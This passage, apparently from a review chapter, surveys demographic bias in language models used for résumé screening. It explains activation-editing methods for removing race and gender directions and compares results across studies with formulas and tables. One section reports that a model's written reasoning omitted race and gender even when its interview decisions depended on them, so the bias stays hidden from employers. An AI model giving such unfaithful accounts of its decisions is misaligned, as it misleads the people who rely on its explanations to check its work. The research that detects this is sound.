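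Prompting involves no further training that could overwrite the original associations. The studies also used different measures. Steed and colleagues compared pronoun probabilities with errors on real biographies. Sivakumar and colleagues used the same sentences and the same choice of occupations in both of the measurements they compared, so their result shows that a bias persists when someone asks the question differently. A link between a general stereotype test and an unrelated task would be much harder to find, as *Choose Your Lenses* and the StereoSet results of Cao and colleagues suggest.

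The unit of comparison matters too. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues and Cao and colleagues asked whether a less biased model gives less biased results. Sivakumar and colleagues asked whether the same occupations stay biased within one model. An example with invented numbers shows that the answers can differ:

| Occupation | Model A, intrinsic | Model A, task | Model B, intrinsic | Model B, task |
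|---|---|---|---|---|
| nurse | −60 | −30 | −30 | −60 |
| secretary | −40 | −20 | −20 | −40 |
| farmer | 40 | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| mechanic | 60 | 30 | 30 | 60 |
| Average size | 50 | 25 | 25 | 50 |

Within each model, the correlation across occupations is 1. But a user who picked model B for its lower intrinsic bias would get twice as much bias on the task.

Apple's averages are little help in choosing a model. With three examples in the prompt, average intrinsic bias and average task bias correlate at about 0.85 across the four models, which is not statistically significant with so few models. Without Llama 3 70B, the correlation is slightly negative. Steed and colleagues also compared occupations within one model and found a correlation of only 0.43, so the unit of comparison cannot explain why the two studies' results differ. The type of adaptation and the choice of measure are more likely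 reasons.

Sivakumar and colleagues make no claim about cause and effect. To show that debiasing a model helps with a task, researchers have to debias the model and then test it on that task. The Apple team took a first step by replacing the outputs of Mistral's ten most biased attention heads (parts that combine information from different words) with their averages. This lowered the average bias from 34.1 to 27.0 points, but the team measured bias only while the model continued a text.

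Limisiewicz and colleagues used DAMA to edit the weights of Llama models and then found a smaller gap on WinoBias. This is direct evidence that changing an LLM's internal associations can reduce bias on a task without fine-tuning. But WinoBias tests nearly the same associations that DAMA edits, so the effect on a less similar task could be much smaller.

Many organizations also fine-tune LLMs. If an organization trains a model on thousands of its own past decisions, much as Steed and colleagues trained theirs on biographies, those decisions may well become the main source of bias. However, the evidence for this comes from small models. The largest model in the fine-tuning studies described here, GPT-Neo, has 2.7 billion weights.

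## Race and gender directions in résumé screening

Limisiewicz and colleagues narrowed the WinoBias gap in Llama models by editing the models' weights, but WinoBias tests whether a model can work out whom a pronoun refers to, which is very different from making a decision about a person. Karvonen and Marks tried a related method on résumé screening, for which some employers already use LLMs. The method changes a model's activations along a race direction and a gender direction, much as Hard Debias changed word vectors. Their result is the clearest success so far for this kind of projection on LLMs.

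### Bias that returns with realistic details

Economists study discrimination by sending employers pairs of applications that are identical except for the name. Karvonen and Marks adapted this method to test language models. They took 111 real résumés from information technology workers and gave each one names and pronouns that suggested a Black or white woman or man. They asked each model whether to interview the candidate, and measured bias as the difference in interview rates between groups. They tested GPT-4o, two versions of Claude Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Flash and four open models with 12 to 27 billion weights.

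Earlier studies, including the one by Tamkin and colleagues, had found that a short instruction could largely remove such bias. Karvonen and Marks tried four instructions, from a brief reminder that discrimination is illegal to a long statement on equal opportunity. One explicitly prohibited both discriminating against historically disadvantaged groups and favouring them. The instructions worked in a simple setting, where the open models' racial gaps stayed below 2 percentage points.

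The researchers then kept the instructions but added the company's name, the job's location and a description of the company's culture from its careers page. With Meta's details, the gap for Mistral Small (24 billion weights) rose from 2 to 11 points, in favour of Black candidates. The commercial models developed gaps of 6 to 9 points. The largest gap, averaged over the four instructions, was 12 points, and some individual combinations of model, context and instruction reached 15.

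The gaps always favoured Black over white candidates and women over men, though the gender gaps were generally smaller. Meta's description included phrases about diversity, but deleting them made little difference.

Asking the commercial models to reason briefly before answering removed their racial gap in prompts with Meta's details. The gap returned when the prompt also told the model to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Part of the reason may be that the simple test was too easy. The open models accepted 86% to 95% of candidates in it, leaving few borderline cases where a name could change the decision.

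The written reasoning never mentioned race or gender, even when the decision depended on them. Claude 4 Sonnet recommended interviewing "Tamika Williams" and described her government experience as transferable. It rejected "Todd Baker", who had the same résumé, and gave his government and military experience as part of the reason. An employer who read only the explanations would not notice the bias.

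### Moving activations to the midpoint

Anti-bias instructions leave the model able to detect a candidate's race and gender. Karvonen and Marks instead tried to hide this information from the model with affine concept editing, which Thomas Marshall and others had used to study how models refuse requests. At each layer, it works as follows:

1. Run the model on many prompts about people from two groups, and average the activations over all tokens for each group. This gives two mean vectors, r₊ and r₋.
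2. Subtract one mean from the other, and divide each coordinate by its standard deviation σ, so that coordinates with large values do not dominate. Scale the result to length 1.
3. Find the midpoint b between the two means along this direction.
4. While the model reads a résumé, move every activation v to the midpoint along the direction.

In symbols:

d = (r₊ − r₋) / (σ + 0.0001)

u = d / |d|

b = ½ × (r₊ · u + r₋ · u)

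v′ = v − (v · u − b)u

The small number in the first formula prevents division by zero. The last formula covers one attribute. The researchers subtracted one such term for race and another for gender, at every token and every layer. Ordinary projection is the same formula with b set to 0.

In an example with invented numbers, the mean activation is (8, 4) for prompts with white names and (5, 0) for prompts with Black names, and both coordinates have the same standard deviation. The difference is (3, 4), so the unit vector in that direction is u = (0.6, 0.8). The two means lie at 8 and 3 along u, and their midpoint is 5.5.

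| Activation | Original | Position along u | Set to zero | Moved to the midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean, white names | (8, 4) | 8 | (3.2, −2.4) | (6.5, 2) |
| Mean, Black names | (5, 0) | 3 | (3.2, −2.4) | (6.5, 2) |
| One candidate | (10, 5) | 10 | (4, −3) | (7.3, 1.4) |

For the last row, v · u − b is 10 − 5.5 = 4.5, and subtracting 4.5 × (0.6, 0.8) from (10, 5) leaves (7.3, 1.4). Both edits make the two groups' means identical, but zeroing moves the three vectors by 8, 3 and 10, while the midpoint edit moves them by only 2.5, 2.5 and 4.5. Zeroing also puts them at a position where none of the original vectors was, and later layers may not handle unfamiliar values well.

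This procedure needs only one label per prompt instead of one per token. Such coarse labels would normally mix gender with occupation, but Karvonen and Marks used scenarios from Tamkin and colleagues that repeat the same situation with different demographic details. Subtracting one mean from the other therefore largely cancels out the occupation.

The method does not have LEACE's guarantee against linear classifiers. If the standard deviations differ, step 2 turns u away from the difference between the means, and the groups can still differ in other directions.

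### Results on four open models

Karvonen and Marks could edit only the open models, because the method needs access to activations. The method reduced bias to under 1 point in most tests and under 2.5 points in all, including tests with General Motors' details and a selective hiring process. They computed the directions from short artificial scenarios in which the models already showed almost no bias, but the directions still worked on real résumés with quite different prompts.

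Editing the race direction also reduced bias when the résumé contained no name. The researchers added membership in a college's alumni network to the résumés, using two historically Black colleges, Howard and Morehouse, and two mostly white ones, Georgetown and Emory. The models favoured candidates linked to the historically Black colleges, so hiding names would not have prevented the bias. The edit greatly reduced this preference. Because the researchers had derived the race direction from separate data, the models were probably inferring race rather than responding only to the colleges' prestige.

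The next table shows the effect on the knowledge test MMLU and on the share of candidates the models accepted.

| Model | MMLU accuracy | Accepted, simple setting | Accepted, realistic setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 79.9% → 79.8% | 86.9% → 85.5% | 39.7% → 32.9% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 75.7% → 75.2% | 95.2% → 94.9% | 79.6% → 79.3% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 77.3% → 76.2% | 92.8% → 94.6% | 83.1% → 86.7% |
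| Gemma 3 12B | 73.2% → 69.5% | 85.6% → 84.9% | 53.5% → 67.0% |

The drop in MMLU score was negligible for Mistral Small and Gemma 2, but the smaller Gemma 3 model lost 3.7 points. Simply zeroing the directions worked on Mistral Small and Gemma 2 in early trials, but left the Gemma 3 models unable to give valid answers. Karvonen and Marks suggest this is because Gemma 3's activations are unusually large.

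They attribute the changes in acceptance rates in the realistic setting mainly to correcting bias. This is not fully convincing for the smaller Gemma 3 model, whose rate rose by 13.5 points. Treating everyone as if they were halfway between the groups should leave the average acceptance rate roughly unchanged. The edit therefore seems to have made this model more lenient overall, which an employer would need to correct for.

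The evidence also covers only one occupational field and two racial groups, and the prompts contained little about the job itself. In the discussion under *Race and Gender Bias*, a forum post about the study, one of the researchers agreed that testing fuller job descriptions would be a useful next step. The same researcher acknowledged that they had not compared the edit with fine-tuning, so the study gives strong evidence that the edit works better than anti-bias prompts on this task, but no evidence that it works better than fine-tuning.

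### A race subspace fitted to one task

Nguyen and Tan had obtained a weaker result a few months earlier with two smaller models, Gemma (2 billion weights) and Llama 3.2 (3 billion). They gave the models short profiles of university or job applicants whose names suggested that they were Asian, Black, Latino or white. For each profile, they calculated the standard deviation of the yes-or-no decisions across the four groups. Their bias score is the average of these standard deviations times 100, so it ranges from 0 to 50.

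The race subspace (a set of directions that together represent race) comes from distributed alignment search. This method takes the model's activations for two applicants and replaces the part of one that lies in a candidate subspace with the same part of the other. It then adjusts the subspace until the swap has the same effect on the decision as giving the first applicant the second's name. In Gemma, the best subspaces had 500 of the activation's 2,048 dimensions and matched the effect of a real name change in about 85% of test cases.

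The researchers then edited the last token's activation at a single layer. One edit replaced the race part with its average over many applicants, and another set it to zero. As a control, they zeroed 500 random dimensions.

| Edit to Gemma | Admissions, bias score | Admissions, accepted | Hiring, bias score | Hiring, accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.5 | 55.4% | 8.6 | 64.4% |
| Race part averaged | 5.8 | 60.4% | 5.3 | 66.7% |
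| Race part zeroed | 2.6 | 62.9% | 0 | 0% |
| Random dimensions zeroed | 0 | 0% | 0 | 0% |

Averaging reduced bias by 57% in admissions and 38% in hiring. Zeroing reduced bias more than averaging in admissions, but in hiring it made the model reject everyone. Rejecting everyone gives a perfect bias score, so the score is only meaningful alongside the acceptance rate.

The edit still worked much better than prompting. Asking Gemma not to discriminate raised its bias score in admissions from 13.5 to 19.6, and stronger wordings made it reject nearly everyone. Llama tended to accept everyone instead.

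The race subspace depended heavily on the form of the prompt. When the same admissions information was presented as a bulleted list, averaging lowered the bias score from 9.5 to 3.1, but mainly because the acceptance rate fell from 41% to 4%. The directions used by Karvonen and Marks held up much better, probably because a subspace with 500 dimensions, fitted to the decisions in one prompt format, also picks up features of that format. A single direction averaged over many different scenarios has less capacity to do so. The larger models may also represent race more consistently, and the two studies cannot separate these explanations.

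### Which groups recent models favour

In *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability*, Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026) tested 20 instruction-tuned and 9 pretrained models on invented candidates for 177 occupations. The instruction-tuned models selected women 13% more often than otherwise identical men and Black candidates 8% more often than white ones, but disabled candidates 6% less often than others. In past experiments, human employers gave 32% fewer positive responses to Black applicants and 41% fewer to disabled ones.

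To see where this pattern came from, Wang and colleagues compared ten models before and after instruction tuning. The advantage for women and for Black candidates grew about fivefold, and the penalty for disabled candidates grew two and a half times. They conclude that this training amplifies the role of demographics, but their data also allow a milder reading, that much of the change came from the models beginning to respond to the candidate at all. The pretrained models barely responded to qualifications either, and the weight on qualifications grew by a factor of 3.4 to 4.5. Relative to qualifications, the preference for women and Black candidates grew somewhat, and the penalty for disability shrank.

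Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, compared models released between 2023 and 2026 on about 6,000 real job postings. GPT-3.5, the oldest, favoured white and male names. None of the newer models significantly favoured white or male names, and most favoured Black and female names. GPT-5.4-mini showed no significant gap in either race or gender. The researchers describe this as a reversal between generations, which fits the data, but their older generation consists of one model.

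*Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) found that five models given Japanese prompts and résumés favored women. The preference persisted when the prompt told the models to disregard names and gender.

Wilson and Caliskan (2024) found a different pattern in *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*. They tested three embedding models, ranking résumés by the cosine similarity between each résumé's vector and the job description's. White names had a significant advantage in 85.1% of the tests, and female names in only 11.1%. In some comparisons, Black men were at a disadvantage every time. All three models derive from a pretrained Mistral model with 7 billion weights. Their further training focused on matching and sorting texts, although one also learned to generate text. They may therefore not have had the training that shifted chat models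 towards women and Black candidates.

The result also depends on how common the names are in text. Matching names by frequency in a different way could reverse which race had the advantage in most tests. The same problem arose in designing CrowS-Pairs.

*Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (Fuentes and Mueller, 2026) found no significant differences in hiring rates between groups in two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3 (8 billion weights), using a modified version of Karvonen and Marks's task. But the models' activations differed between groups along a direction representing expertise. Fuentes and Mueller found this direction by comparing statements such as "I'm just starting to learn about this topic" with statements by experts. Adding it to the activations of the smaller Gemma model raised the hiring rate from 49.6% to 74.6%, and subtracting it lowered the rate to 24.8%. A model can thus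 pass a hiring test while still representing groups differently in a way that could affect other decisions, though the experiment does not show that this happens without intervention.

Salary estimates gave the opposite result for gender. Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026), in *Before a Human Reads the Name*, had five models estimate salaries for 2,484 résumés, each in male and female versions. The models estimated each salary twice, once in the role of an ordinary recruiter and once as a senior expert. The male versions got higher average estimates in all ten combinations of model and role, but they also contained words such as "decisive" where the female versions had words such as "empathetic".

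A smaller experiment with 300 résumés and four models separated the effect of a male name, title and pronouns from the effect of male-coded wording. With the wording held constant, the male name, title and pronouns significantly raised the estimate in three models in the recruiter role but only one in the expert role. Male-coded wording raised it in every case.

| Study | Decision | Race | Gender |
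|---|---|---|---|
| Karvonen and Marks | interview | Black candidates favoured, by up to 12 points | women favoured, usually by less |
| Wang and colleagues, instruction-tuned models | hiring | Black candidates chosen 8% more often | women chosen 13% more often |
| Gao and colleagues, GPT-3.5 | phone interview | white names favoured by 2.1 points | men favoured by 1.9 points |
| Gao and colleagues, newer models | phone interview | no gap, or Black names favoured by up to 3.0 points | no gap, or women favoured by up to 5.8 points |
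| Wilson and Caliskan | ranking by similarity | white names usually favoured | women rarely favoured |
| Nguyen and Tan, Gemma | university admission | white and Asian names favoured | not reported |
| Nguyen and Tan, Llama 3.2 | hiring | Asian and Latino names favoured | not reported |
| Fuentes and Mueller | hiring | no significant gap | no significant gap |
| Keita and colleagues | salary estimate | depends on the model | men's estimates 1.0% to 2.8% higher |

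GPT-4o-mini's gender gap depends on the decision being tested. Gao and colleagues found that it favoured women for interviews, while Keita and colleagues found that it gave higher salary estimates for the male versions. When the wording was held constant, a male name did not significantly change the estimate, so the salary gap came mostly or entirely from the wording of the descriptions.

### When the direction of bias is unknown

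Several debiasing methods assume that the user knows the direction of a model's bias. One-sided CDA trains on swapped sentences alone, some fine-tuning methods train on replies that go against a stereotype, and Sivakumar and colleagues put reversed stereotypes in the prompt. These methods can help if a model associates management with men, but they can increase the bias if it already favours women when it selects managers.

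A correction that raised women's interview rate by 2 points would almost exactly close the 1.9-point gap that Gao and colleagues measured in GPT-3.5. The same correction would widen the gap in Claude 3 Haiku, which already favoured women by 5.8 points, to 7.8 points.

Testing the model first to see which group it favors would help, but the result may not hold for the next task. According to *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026), non-white candidates had an advantage when the job advertisement used inclusive language and a disadvantage when it used language about cultural fit, so a fixed correction in one direction cannot fix both.

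Affine concept editing avoids this difficulty because the midpoint is the same whichever group the model favours. Nguyen and Tan's averaging has the same advantage, and two-sided CDA also aims for balance. But the user must still decide which attributes to edit. Editing race and gender would not necessarily reduce the penalty Wang and colleagues found for disabled candidates, and a direction based on Black and white names may not cover Asian or Latino candidates.

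### Why projection worked here and mostly failed on StereoSet

Chand and colleagues also removed directions from the activations of LLMs, but the models' stereotype scores fell in fewer than half of the runs. The studies' methods differ in almost every respect.

| | Chand and colleagues | Nguyen and Tan | Karvonen and Marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model size | 1–7 billion weights | 2–3 billion | 12–27 billion |
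| Data for the directions | short phrases such as "He is" and "She is" | applicant profiles with different names | varied decision scenarios |
| Layers edited | one, or the last five | one | all |
| New value | zero | average or zero | midpoint |
| Outcome | preference between sentences | admission or hiring | interview |

Using the midpoint instead of zero explains only part of the difference. The midpoint was essential for Gemma 3, and averaging prevented the collapse that zeroing caused in Nguyen and Tan's hiring test. But zeroing worked on Gemma 2 and Mistral Small, and it reduced bias in admissions more than averaging did. The choice of value therefore seems to affect mainly how much damage an edit does.

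Editing every layer probably helps, because later layers can otherwise rebuild the removed information from other tokens. But it is not always necessary, since Nguyen and Tan cut bias by about half by editing a single layer. They chose that layer because the race information there affected the decision. Chand and colleagues instead edited the same late layers for every kind of bias.

The data used to compute the directions may matter more. A direction computed from "He is" and "She is" could partly represent the pronouns themselves, which would help little with a sentence about a nurse or an engineer. Varied scenarios give a better estimate of what the model represents about the person.

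The outcome measure is perhaps the most important difference. In the résumé test, the two versions differ only in cues about race or gender, so a model that cannot use those cues must treat both versions alike. StereoSet instead compares two statements about the same person, as in the item about the Hispanic neighbour. An edit that perfectly hid his ethnicity would still leave the model with a preference between the statements, perhaps for the shorter one, so there is no reason to expect its stereotype score to move to 50.

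*Beyond Forgetting* (2026) fits this explanation. Its direction was the difference between stereotyped and anti-stereotyped StereoSet sentences, rather than between two groups. Training two 7-billion-parameter models to change their internal representations along that direction consistently lowered their stereotype rates. This evidence is limited because the direction and the test both came from StereoSet, but it shows that changing a model along a direction that matches what StereoSet measures can change its score.

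Karvonen and Marks wanted to stop race and gender from affecting their models' decisions, not to remove stereotypes, and they note that an edited model may still associate nurses with caregiving. Their method could therefore do poorly on StereoSet, and the projection by Chand and colleagues might do better on résumés than its StereoSet results suggest. Running both methods on both tests would show how much of the difference in their results comes from the choice of test. No known study has done this, although one may exist.
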